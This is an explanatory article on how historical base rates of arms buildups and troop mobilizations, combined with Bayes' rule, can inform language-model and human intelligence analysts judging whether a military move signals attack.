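# Giving language model analysts historical base rates of arms buildups and mobilizations

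## Why a military buildup is hard to read, and what a base rate adds

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence work that tries to warn a government of a possible attack by another state in time for the government to act. Much of the evidence is military, such as the weapons a rival buys over years and the troops it moves over days. A base rate is the share of similar past moves that ended in an attack. The CIA tried out the arithmetic for using such numbers in 1967. The subject has come up again because intelligence services now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of their reading and drafting.

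In September 2026 Belarus moved mechanized and tank battalions towards its borders with Poland and Lithuania for four days of exercises. One training ground was about six kilometres from Lithuanian territory, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Belarus holds 'defensive' military drills near borders with Poland, Lithuania* (2026). Part of the exercise took place near the Suwałki Corridor, the 104-kilometre stretch of border that joins the Baltic states to the rest of NATO. UNN's *Belarus has massed troops and tanks near the Suwałki Corridor* (2026) reports that the chief of the general staff denied any offensive intent. It also reports the defence ministry's statement that the numbers were below the threshold at which the Vienna Document, a 2011 agreement on military transparency, requires a state to notify others.

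A Polish or Lithuanian analyst could read this in at least five ways. It may have been routine training, as Minsk said. It may have been preparation for an attack. Belarus let Russia use its territory as a staging ground for the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Cynthia Grabo, a US Defense Department warning analyst for thirty years, lists calling a deployment an exercise among the simple ruses that can still lull suspicion (*Warning Intelligence*, 1987). It may have been a bluff. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told the Kyiv Independent he thought the threat on Belarus's border with Ukraine was meant to pull Ukrainian units away from the front. It may have been meant to deter NATO from some step of its own. Or the troops may have been there for defence, because Minsk feared an attack. This last reading has some basis, since a year earlier Poland had sent 40,000 troops to its border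 ahead of joint Russian and Belarusian drills (TVP World, *Poland sends 40,000 troops to border before Russian military drills*, 2025).

The tanks look much the same in all five cases, and closer observation only partly helps to tell the cases apart. Grabo lists the questions an analyst asks first: whether the rival is mobilizing, whether units have left their home stations, how far logistical preparations have progressed, whether the army is requisitioning civilian transport, and whether secrecy is unusually tight. Good answers establish what the rival could do next week, but its actions depend on a political decision that its leaders may not have made yet. They may delay an offensive for weeks or months while they try to get what they want by other means, so a force that is bluffing in March can attack in May from the same positions.

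A military buildup would be hard to read even if the rival were completely honest. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the Admiralty intended. Estonia is a current example. It has placed an important brigade about 50 kilometres from the Russian border in case Russia escalates, and is acquiring weapons that could strike deep inside Russia, as Frølich (2026), in *Flytter tropper tættere på den russiske grænse*, reported from the Financial Times. Estonia sees these steps as defensive, but to Russia they can look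 like a threat. Jervis added that a state sure of its own good intentions tends to assume that its rival knows them, and then takes the rival's alarm as proof of aggression.

An analyst who mistakes defensive preparations for plans to attack can help cause a war. Mobilizing in response may deter an undecided rival, but Grabo warns that it could also provoke a pre-emptive strike that would otherwise never have happened. The danger of mistaking a planned attack for a bluff is more obvious. British governments in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, and Jervis argues that the resulting policy helped destroy Europe. Always warning of an attack is not safe either. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so each warning was accurate when issued but looked false a few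 days later. When he attacked on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces.

An official therefore needs a probability, and how high it must be before anyone acts depends on the stakes. Grabo thinks the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet in early December 1941 if it had judged the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor to be even 10%. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait for clearer signs than one that could not.

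### The terms and the arithmetic

According to a rule Grabo draws from history, a massive and sudden buildup, beyond any legitimate defensive need, carries a probability, even a high one, that the state intends to use it. This is a kind of base rate, but Grabo lists no cases and gives no figure for how many ended in war. The rule also applies only after the analyst has decided that the buildup exceeds defensive need, which was most of what was in doubt. Discussing political signs of war in the same monograph, Grabo cautions that a country's past behavior may be very little guide to what it does next. Both remarks could be true, since the first is about many countries together and the second about a single country, but only a count of cases would show how far each one holds.

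An *arms buildup* is a rapid rise in a state's weapons, forces or military spending over months or years. Estonia's purchase of long-range weapons would contribute to one. A buildup is mutual when two rivals arm at the same time. In a *mobilization*, a state readies or moves its existing forces over days or weeks, for example by calling up reserves or by massing battalions at a border, as Belarus did. The two need separate counts because a buildup may last a decade without a crisis, while a mobilization usually happens during one.

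A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Suppose a historian finds 200 occasions on which a state massed troops at a disputed border, and an attack followed within three months on 20 of them. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The 200 occasions are the reference class, and the *base rate* of attack is 20 in 200, or 10%.

Now a rival masses troops at a disputed border. An analyst who trusts the historian's count puts the chance of attack at 10% before looking at anything else about the case. This is the *prior probability*. The next day, a satellite photograph shows field hospitals going up behind the troops. The probability after taking the photograph into account is the *posterior probability*, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. The analyst must not count the massing of troops again, because it was already used to place the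 case among the 200.

How far the photograph should move the estimate depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Say that armies put up field hospitals before 60% of attacks, and in 10% of the cases where no attack follows. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

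posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%.

Counting cases gives the same answer as the formula. Of the 20 cases that ended in attack, 12 (60%) had field hospitals. Of the 180 that did not, 18 (10%) had them. So 12 of the 30 cases with field hospitals ended in attack, which is 40%. An analyst who ignored the history and started from even odds would have arrived at 6 to 1, or about 86%. *Base-rate neglect* means giving a relevant base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires when details of the case are also available. Here it more than doubles the estimated chance of attack.

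*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the prior of 1 to 9 is −2.20 and the likelihood ratio of 6 is +1.79, which sum to −0.41, the logarithm of 2/3. If the analyst then learns that the rival's officers are still going on leave, which is half as probable before an attack as otherwise, the ratio of one half adds −0.69. The total is −1.10, or odds of 1 to 3, and the probability falls to 25%. This scale makes it easy to see which item of evidence changed the estimate most, and in which direction. The sum is right only if each ratio takes account of the items before it, so a second photograph of the same hospital does not add another 1.79.

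Everything above depends on the choice of the 200 cases. If the historian had instead counted every announced exercise near a border, and there were 2,000 of them with the same 20 attacks, the base rate would have been 1%, and a likelihood ratio of 6 would have raised it to only about 6%. In practice, the likelihood ratio would also change with the set of cases. Much of the scholarly disagreement is about which comparison cases to use.

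The starting point mattered just as much when the CIA applied the rule to a real buildup. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the agency's Office of Current Intelligence went back in 1967 to the evidence on Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba in 1962, to estimate whether Moscow would send strategic missiles or only other military aid. Before 1962 the Soviet Union had never shipped strategic missiles to a foreign country, and aerial photography had confirmed none of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba. Given that record, the office set the odds of missiles at 1 to 10 for January 1962. Evidence from the following months raised them to 1 to 3 by the middle of September and to even odds by the end of the first week of October.

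The evidence had multiplied the odds by about 3.3 at first and by 10 in total. With the same evidence, starting odds of 1 to 100 would have given a 9% chance in October, and starting odds of 1 to 2 would have given 83%. Zlotnick conceded that the starting odds can dominate the result when there are few separate items of evidence. Collection on Cuba had been massive, but the reports covered comparatively few subjects. He thought an analyst in that position should perhaps report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. The people choosing the likelihood ratios also had an advantage over analysts in 1962, because they already knew that the missiles had come.

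The 1 to 10 was a judgment, informed by a record that contained no earlier shipment. Bayes' rule can be applied to any prior, whether it comes from a count, a hunch or habit. A base rate adds a starting point that someone else can check.

### What a language model analyst is

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to a service that can go where they cannot. A language model analyst, here meaning a language model whose user asks it what a military move means or how likely an attack is, takes on some of the sense-making. It may work only from the text it is given, or as an agent with tools for opening files, retrieving documents and running code.

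In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked several models to make forecasts from news reports, without supplying a count of how earlier buildups had ended. For 27 February 2026, the day before American and Israeli forces struck Iran, they gave the models a file of dated reports, newest first, and left in overlapping and conflicting accounts of the same events. They then asked a question, such as whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, and told the models to end the answer with a probability.

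The models disagreed about what the American deployment meant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called its scale "extraordinary by any historical measure", without citing any historical cases, and reasoned that a force of that size had become hard to withdraw without losing credibility. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and read the buildup mainly as leverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash leaned towards real preparation for war when asked about strikes, and towards coercive diplomacy when asked about sanctions. One night and one crisis are too little evidence to show which approach is better, but the disagreement does show that military buildups, long ambiguous to human analysts, are ambiguous to language models too.

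Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents 843 synthetic records, drawn from historical analogs, expert assessments and operational simulations, and asked whether an attacker's chance of decisive success in 2028 exceeded 50%. The agents could write code and had to decide how much weight to give each source. They also had prior beliefs, which Yang defines as the assessments agents reveal before seeing any evidence about the case. The person delegating the work may not know what an agent's prior is. Someone who supplies a base rate is therefore adding it to a prior the agent already has.

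These readings could reach people who act on them. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments and would flag trends for them to review, but would not do their thinking for them. It may be hard to keep drafting separate from thinking, since the key judgments are where an assessment states its probabilities. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that such tools would be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence,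 But Not the System Around It* (2026).

Researchers also put models in simulated crises, where a misreading does no direct harm but may shape what people expect of real crises. In *The Prompt War* (2025), for instance, a model scored the case for invasion in hundreds of invented vignettes, scoring each one 100 times.

Whether a base rate is worth giving to such a model depends on three questions. How often did past buildups and mobilizations end in an attack, and how much does that figure change when scholars choose different cases? Does the model use the figure, or does it stop using it once it has the details of the case? And does the figure improve the judgment about a particular brigade at a particular border?

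## How often arms buildups were followed by war

Political scientists have been counting how often arms buildups were followed by war since the 1970s. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998, roughly two years after both had begun to arm. Greece and the Ottoman Empire were competing to buy battleships in 1914 but did not go to war with each other that year. Most of the counts start from militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Researchers then check whether the two states had been arming before the dispute and whether it became a war. The percentages therefore describe pairs of states that are already in a dispute. Estonia's purchase of long-range weapons would not by itself put Estonia and Russia in that group.

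### How scholars measure a mutual buildup

The debate grew out of *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979), a study of disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, took the rate at which the curve was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates. The product should be high only if both were arming quickly, but a high rate for one power can make up for a low rate for the other. To use invented figures, two states whose spending grows by 10% a year score 100, and so do two neighbors whose spending grows by 40% and 2.5%. The second pair is a unilateral buildup, in which one side arms and the other barely responds.

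Diehl's 1983 reply, also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, required each state to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute, so the state growing at 2.5% would not qualify. Michael Horn's 1987 measure requires, roughly, that each state's spending be growing faster than its own long-run average and that the growth be speeding up.

Under either rule, a dispute in which only one state had been arming counts as a dispute without a mutual buildup. If an analyst's own country has a flat military budget, the rate for disputes without a mutual buildup therefore applies, even if the rival is arming. Diehl also tested whether unilateral buildups made war more likely and found no link there either.

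Many of these scholars call any mutual buildup an arms race. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou use the term only for mutual buildups in which each state is known to be arming against the other, and they point out that spending figures cannot show why a state is arming. Two states may both be arming against a third, or replacing ships that new technology has made obsolete. By their standard, all the counts below are of mutual buildups, not necessarily arms races.

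Two countries can pass Diehl's test without reacting to each other when military spending is rising in many countries at once. World military spending rose in 2025 for the eleventh year running, to $2.887 trillion, according to DW's *SIPRI* (2026), an article on data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. CFR's *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* reports that spending grew by 14% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia. Two European allies whose spending grew at the average European rate for three years would pass the test, although both are worried about Russia and not about each other. Allies seldom get into militarized disputes, so most such pairs stay out of the counts. But spending is also rising in pairs of countries that do have disputes, and some of those pairs would pass the test even though neither country had reacted to the other.

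Datasets can disagree even about a single pair of states. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that one group of scholars found mutual buildups between Greece and Turkey in the mid-1930s and the late 1970s, while another found none in the whole history of Greece's relations with Turkey and the Ottoman Empire. That history includes four wars and the battleship race of 1912–14. Some of the problem is in the raw data. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that gaps and measurement errors in military spending figures threaten existing findings, and they have built a new dataset that estimates the missing values. Three of the four counts in the next table are decades older than that dataset.

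### Four counts

Wallace and Diehl both counted serious disputes between major powers, Diehl for the years 1816 to 1970. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle their disagreement by testing different measures on different lists of disputes. Her row in the table applies Diehl's measure to a longer list of major states' disputes. The last row is a 2025 count of 2,324 confrontations between *strategic rivals*, states whose leaders regard each other as enemies. A confrontation counts as a war if at least 1,000 people died. It counts as following a mutual buildup if the buildup started before the confrontation and was still going on. The measure of buildups in this row is provisional.

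| Count | War after a mutual buildup | War without one | Likelihood ratio of a buildup | Likelihood ratio of no buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 12.9 | 0.12 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Strategic rivals, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.8 | 0.93 |

According to Diehl's own summary, 25% of disputes after a mutual buildup became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such buildup before them. Those figures fit 3 of 12 disputes and 10 of 13 wars. Readers may also see the counts given as 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, which come from the same four numbers with the rows and columns swapped, apparently by mistake. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9 either way.

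### Why 82% became a quarter

Diehl tried to replicate Wallace's result and could not. Wallace had never released the index, so nobody could check which disputes scored high or why, and the formula could give high scores to unilateral buildups. Critics also objected that Wallace split the world wars into pairs of states and counted each pair as a separate dispute that had escalated, even where the states were already fighting somebody else. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. Both had been arming for years, mostly against other enemies, so their spending is poor evidence about why the Soviet Union attacked Japan that August.

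The totals give a rough idea of how much each problem mattered. Wallace and Diehl both list 73 disputes that ended without war, but Wallace lists 26 wars and Diehl lists 13. Suppose the two lists are otherwise alike and all 13 wars missing from Diehl's list had followed a buildup. Removing them would leave Wallace with 10 wars in the 15 disputes that followed a buildup, which is 67%, and a likelihood ratio still above 11. On those assumptions, most of the fall to 25% came from changing the measure of a buildup, and the world wars mattered less than their prominence in the argument suggests. Sample's results fit this, since they changed little when the disputed world-war pairs were removed.

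Diehl concluded that mutual buildups and war had no apparent relationship, but his sample was too small to support much of a conclusion either way. Three of the 12 disputes with a buildup ended in war, compared with about 1.8 expected if buildups had no bearing on war. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Treating the disputes as independent, a 95% confidence interval for his likelihood ratio runs from about 0.6 to 6, so the data are consistent with war being somewhat less likely after a buildup or much more likely. A change in one dispute would also shift the estimate considerably. The ratio would be 1.2 with two wars after a buildup and 2.6 with four.

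Sample's 257 disputes support a firmer conclusion. By chance, about 6.4 wars would have followed a mutual buildup, but 14 did, a gap that chance would produce about three times in 10,000. Her interval runs from 1.6 to 4.2, well within Diehl's, so their numbers differed less than their conclusions did. She also found a positive and statistically significant relationship using Horn's measure and with each list of disputes she tried.

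Sample then found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had listed as buildups without escalation were between states that went to war with each other within five years. A count that stops when the dispute ends would miss those wars. An analyst who wants a five-year forecast should therefore use a five-year count, and should count disputes without a buildup over the same period, since some of those pairs also fought later.

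The 2025 count looks like the most reliable of the four because it has the most cases, but it has a weakness that Wallace's critics would recognize. It contains 200 wars between pairs of rivals, while the Correlates of War project, the standard academic list, has only 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1992, so large wars must appear many times, once for each pair of rivals in them. The pairs in one world war are not independent evidence, so the true uncertainty is greater than a calculation treating all 2,324 cases as independent would suggest.

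### What the likelihood ratio adds

In Wallace's data, 23 of the 26 wars (88%) followed a mutual buildup, as did 5 of the 73 disputes that did not become wars (7%). Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio of 12.9. The other ratios in the table are calculated the same way.

Each percentage reflects both how dangerous disputes on that list were in general and how much a buildup added to the danger. War followed 26% of all Wallace's disputes, 15% of Diehl's, 12% of Sample's and 9% of the rivals' confrontations. These gaps largely reflect which incidents each scholar included. War followed buildups at almost the same rate in Diehl's data (25%) and Sample's (26%), but Sample's disputes led to war less often overall, so a buildup was a stronger sign of war in her data.

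An analyst can keep a study's ratio but replace its average risk of war with an estimate for the current dispute. If other evidence puts the chance of war at 5%, and the analyst then learns that both states have been arming rapidly, Wallace's ratio would raise the estimate to 40%, Diehl's to 9%, Sample's to 12% and the one from the rivals' data to 13%. An analyst who used the 26% directly from Sample's table would be assuming that the current dispute was as dangerous as the average one on her list.

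Sample's 26% already includes the buildup, so multiplying by the ratio of 2.6 would count it twice. An analyst can instead start from the odds of war across all her disputes, 31 to 226, and multiply by 2.6 to get 14 to 39, which is 26% again. Applying the same ratio to a new dispute is a judgment.

Even so, a ratio between 2 and 3 is modest, less than half the invented ratio of 6 for the field hospitals in the earlier example. A mutual buildup should make an analyst somewhat more worried about a dispute, but in three of the four counts at least 74% of such disputes ended without war.

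### Wars without a buildup

Counts that start from disputes cannot show whether arming prevents disputes. If two states arm so heavily that neither dares to threaten the other, their buildup has deterred a dispute and never enters the data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying the buildups first. They took strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, marked the periods in which each pair had been arming against each other, and only then checked for disputes and wars. Both were more likely during those periods, whereas successful deterrence would have made disputes rarer. The result held in a second model, which treated the outbreak and escalation of disputes as separate processes in case old hostility was causing both the arming and the fighting.

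According to a 2017 survey of the field, only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed an arms race as Gibler and colleagues measured it. The other 66, or 84%, did not, a figure more useful to an analyst for judging quiet years than for judging arms races. Some of the 66 may have involved states that were not strategic rivals and so fell outside the search, but the figure is in line with Diehl's 77% and with the 2025 count, in which 90% of wars had no mutual buildup before them. Sample's share was 55%. Wallace's data was the only set in which nearly all wars followed a buildup.

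Because 84% of the wars had no buildup before them, the absence of a buildup can lower the probability of war only slightly. The likelihood ratio of seeing no buildup is the share of wars without one, divided by the share of peaceful outcomes without one. The second share cannot be more than 100%, so the ratio cannot be less than 0.84. An analyst who starts at 10% and learns that the two states have not been arming should lower the estimate to no less than 8.5%. The last column of the table has similar values, except in Wallace's row, where no buildup would divide the odds of war by eight. An analyst who relied on that 1979 article would therefore give far too low a probability of war when a rival's budget is flat.

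### After 1945

Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to all militarized disputes, including those between minor states. She found no pattern of escalation among major states after the Second World War, and found that the patterns in other disputes were "substantially altered". Her later work is commonly summarized as showing that the link between buildups and war disappeared after 1945, which is a broader claim than these findings support.

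Major powers have hardly fought each other since 1945, so no count for that period could have found much of a link between their buildups and war. A likelihood ratio starts from the share of wars that followed a buildup, and that share is close to meaningless when there are almost no wars. The Soviet and American buildups of the Cold War are equally compatible with the view that nuclear weapons made arming safe and the view that the two countries were lucky. Sample thought no single theory could explain the change after 1945, and combined objective threat, psychology and shifting ideas about politics.

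Sample also found in the same article that, over the whole period, mutual buildups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major states and in disputes between two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. A ratio of 2.6 therefore has no support for a dispute between Russia and Estonia, whereas Belarus and Lithuania would count as two minor states. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in virtually all circumstances, so the subject of a dispute deserves at least as much attention as the arms buildup.

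### Seventy-five years of military spending

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) combined data on military spending and armed conflicts for 161 countries over 75 years. They tested whether a country was more likely to be in a conflict in years when it spent more than usual. They compared each country with itself, which removes the effect of lasting features such as a hostile neighbor. They also controlled for worldwide changes from year to year and for whether the country had been in a conflict the year before.

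Before adjusting for differences between countries and for worldwide trends, a 12% rise in military spending, about the average size of a yearly change in either direction, went with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of conflict in the same year. After these adjustments, the difference almost disappeared, and the chance of conflict was no higher two or three years later. Over ten years or more, it was about 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average chance of 26%. If a country raised spending by 12% every year for a decade, its risk would fall by 8.3% of its usual level, or about two percentage points for the average country.

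Most of this evidence is about civil war. Benmelech and Monteiro count any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. In their yearly records, countries were in a civil conflict 24% of the time and in a conflict with another state 3% of the time. The long-run decline came entirely from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups, and they found no discernible effect on conflicts between states. The result is therefore reassuring about a government that arms and faces an insurgency, but has little bearing on whether Belarus will attack Lithuania.

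They also studied pairs of countries, which is closer to the warning analyst's problem. They found that higher spending had no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries at any point up to 20 years, though the data contained at most 40 such conflicts. A decline appeared only when they added indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11% rise in the pair's joint spending was then associated with a 5.4% fall in the chance of conflict ten years later, from an average of 2% to about 1.9%. Their abstract is more definite than this analysis, reporting that higher spending causes a decrease in conflict between states.

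Two further results make it risky to treat the headline finding as a general rule. In data ending in 1997 or earlier, the short-run relationship between spending and conflict was positive, though it had been weakening since the 1970s. The long-run benefit appeared only in democracies, where a 12% rise in spending went with a 3.6% fall in the risk of conflict. In autocracies, the same rise in spending went with a 0.84% increase in risk. The paper suggests that democracies are more likely to be arming for defense. If so, the average effect combines buildups with different purposes, and an analyst assessing one rival needs to know that rival's purpose.

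None of this contradicts the dispute counts. A 12% rise in one country's budget is ordinary, whereas the dispute counts concern pairs of states that have both been arming fast and have already clashed. Ordinary increases could be harmless on average while the rare mutual buildup is still a warning sign.

### Whether arming causes the wars that follow it

*Deterrence* theory holds that a stronger army makes attack less likely by raising the losses an attacker can expect. The four dispute counts give it little support, since war was more frequent after a mutual buildup in all of them, although Diehl's difference could easily be chance. Benmelech and Monteiro find some support for it in civil conflicts, but they also show that the effect can be weak even when the mechanism works. Higher spending made wars deadlier and shifted casualties onto the other side, yet it barely changed how often wars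 happened.

The *steps to war* theory, developed by the political scientist John Vasquez, predicts the reverse. Two states have a quarrel, usually over territory, and each responds with the usual measures of power politics, such as arming and finding allies. Each measure makes the other side more suspicious, strengthens hardliners at home and closes off compromise, so the next dispute is more dangerous than the last. In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) argued along these lines that leaders who share a belief in armed strength read a dispute differently when both sides are arming. She found that mutual buildups still predicted escalation after controlling for the issue at stake, the history of disputes, the balance of power and the burden of military spending on each state.

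A simpler possibility than either theory is that governments arm because they expect a war. The buildup would then come before the war without causing it. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample's first article, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wrote that scholars still had to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample's controls make a spurious link less likely but cannot rule it out, because no dataset records what leaders privately expected.

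Benmelech and Monteiro use the same problem to argue that the true effect should be no higher than their estimate. If governments raise military spending when they see a war coming, spending will look more dangerous than it is. This argument works only if expected war is the main distortion. An economic collapse could cut a military budget and start a rebellion in the same year, which would make spending look more protective than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro tested for this by adding national income to the calculation, and the estimates hardly changed.

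Why buildups precede wars matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to arm in reply, but less to a forecaster. Wallace argued that an arms race was at least an early warning indicator, and it would still be one if states were only preparing for a war they expected. But if the forecast already accounts for a long rivalry and a territorial dispute, the full ratio of 2.6 is too large an adjustment. For the government, if buildups only reflect expected wars, arming in reply costs money and may deter the other side. If Vasquez is right, it turns a unilateral buildup into a mutual one and adds to the danger.

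Nioutsikos and colleagues describe how Greek leaders considered attacking the Ottoman Empire shortly before the First World War. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships were due to arrive first. Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and the staff officer Ioannis Metaxas began to seriously consider attacking before they did. Then the First World War broke out, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. A researcher counting buildups and wars might miss this case, or would otherwise record it as a buildup that ended peacefully.

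## How often mobilizations were followed by attack

Since 1945, roughly one in five international crises that began with a nonviolent military move, such as massing troops near a border, escalated to serious clashes or war. Warning analysts usually have to assess a troop movement rather than a decade of arms purchases, and this is the closest published figure to a base rate for that problem. It is easy to misuse because it leaves out many surprise attacks and counts violence by either side.

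### One word for several moves

Mobilization in the broad sense covers at least five moves. A *call-up* brings reservists and other civilians into the army. A *forward deployment* brings existing units closer to a likely front, and an *alert* raises the readiness of units where they stand. A *show of force* puts ships, aircraft or troops where a rival will see them. An *exercise* is practice, usually with a planned end date.

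Alerts, forward deployments and call-ups mean different things because they differ in the burden they impose and in what they make possible. An alert may take little effort and end the same evening. A forward deployment adds no soldiers but shortens the time a victim would have to react. A call-up adds many soldiers but takes them from their jobs, so a government seldom orders one lightly and can hardly hide it. For this reason Travlos, in *Mobilization Follies in International Relations*, counts only call-ups, partial or full. He quotes the Greek prime minister Venizelos on how much people detest a general mobilization. An exercise can also become a forward deployment if the troops stay, as some of Russia's did in Belarus before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

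Datasets categorize these moves differently. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, give separate codes to shows of force, alerts, mobilizations and border fortifications between 1816 and 2014. They warn that a higher code does not mean a more serious act.

Their confrontation file can't provide a base rate for attacks after mobilization because it gives only the highest act by any state in each confrontation. A mobilization that led to an attack therefore appears as an attack. An analyst who counted how many of the confrontations filed under mobilization became wars would find none, however often mobilizations actually led to war. Calculating the base rate requires the companion file of individual events or a different dataset.

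### How a crisis gets into the ICB data

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project counts a state as being in crisis when its top decision-makers see a threat to basic values, know that they have limited time to respond, and think military hostilities are likely (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*). Researchers look for evidence of all three conditions in diaries, memoirs and speeches. The current release, *Version 16* (2025), contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021.

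The *trigger* is the event that first put one of the states into this position. Researchers assign it to one of nine types, which include verbal, political, economic and violent acts. Type 7, the nonviolent military act, includes shows of force, war games, mobilizations, troop movements and changes to an offensive posture. In July 1951, for example, Pakistan alarmed India's leaders by moving a brigade to a point 15 miles from the Kashmir district of Poonch. Researchers recorded the episode as the Punjab War Scare and coded its trigger as type 7, the same code they would have given a call-up of half a million reservists.

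Most exercises near a border do not alarm any head of government, so they are not in the data. Belarus's four days of drills in September 2026 would qualify only if leaders in Vilnius or Warsaw had thought that fighting was likely and time was short. If they did not, a rate calculated from crises is far too high a starting point.

### The rates since 1945

*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) uses the ICB data to measure how far crises since 1945 escalated. About a quarter passed without violence, about a third went no further than minor clashes, another quarter reached serious clashes, and 17% became full-scale wars. In total, about 42% reached serious clashes or worse. The paper also divides the crises by trigger and by how much the leaders thought was at stake.

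| Crises since 1945 | Share reaching serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| All crises | about 42% |
| Began with violence, direct or indirect | 61% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move | 19% |
| Leaders saw a threat to the state's existence | 69% |
| Lower stakes | 37% |

The 42% average for all crises is a bad prior for a troop movement because it includes crises that began with violence, which escalated more often. If crises with other triggers escalated about 21% of the time, just over half of all crises must have begun violently to produce that average. An analyst who saw troops massing and started from 42% would overestimate the historical risk by more than a factor of two.

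Even the 19% combines serious clashes with war, and Rao does not separate them. If wars made up the same share of serious outcomes here as in crises generally (17 in every 42), the chance of full-scale war after a nonviolent military trigger would be about 8%. That is a rough guess, but it illustrates how much the rate depends on what counts as an "attack". The 19% is the relevant figure for a government worried about an artillery duel on its border, while something nearer 8% is more relevant to one worried about losing its capital.

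The stakes also matter a good deal, but an analyst cannot raise the 19% just because a crisis looks existential. Existential crises may also tend to begin with violence, in which case the 69% already includes much of the trigger's effect.

Rao publishes the percentages without the number of crises behind them. Anyone can count the crises using the date and two other columns in the ICB data, which are free to download. In the 2003 codebook, those two columns are BREAK, for the type of trigger, and VIOL, for the violence in the crisis as a whole on a scale from 1 to 4. Among crises after 1945 with a BREAK of 7, about 19% should have a VIOL of 3 or 4.

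### Why troops look no worse than words

Surprisingly, crises that opened with a troop movement were no more likely to lead to bloodshed than crises that opened with a speech or an embargo. They were slightly less likely to, but the gap is too small to mean much. If each group contained 100 crises, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about half the time. Chance could hardly explain the gap between 19% and 61% with samples near that size.

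Part of the explanation is how crises enter the data. In November 1963 Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus, proposed amending the constitution to make the country a unitary state, which put Turkey into a crisis. Few constitutional proposals make a foreign government expect war. Rao is therefore comparing only the words and troop movements that frightened a government. In ordinary times, a troop movement may still be much more likely than a speech to start a crisis, despite the similarity between the two groups in the data.

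Surprise attacks are the more serious problem. If a state hides its preparations, the other side has no reason for alarm until the attack begins. The Cuban exiles who landed at the Bay of Pigs had trained for months, but the ICB crisis begins on 15 April 1961, when B-26 bombers supplied by the United States hit Cuban targets. The trigger was violent, so the case belongs with the 61%. A case would be classified the same way if an intelligence service had spotted the preparations but its government had dismissed the warning. For an analyst whose leaders are not yet worried, 19% could therefore be too low, even though it is too high for a routine exercise.

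A trigger is also only the event that starts a crisis. If two governments quarrel over a treaty for a month before either masses troops, the crisis still has a political trigger. The 23% must include some such crises. An analyst who sees a buildup begin in the fifth week of a crisis will not find a rate for it in the table.

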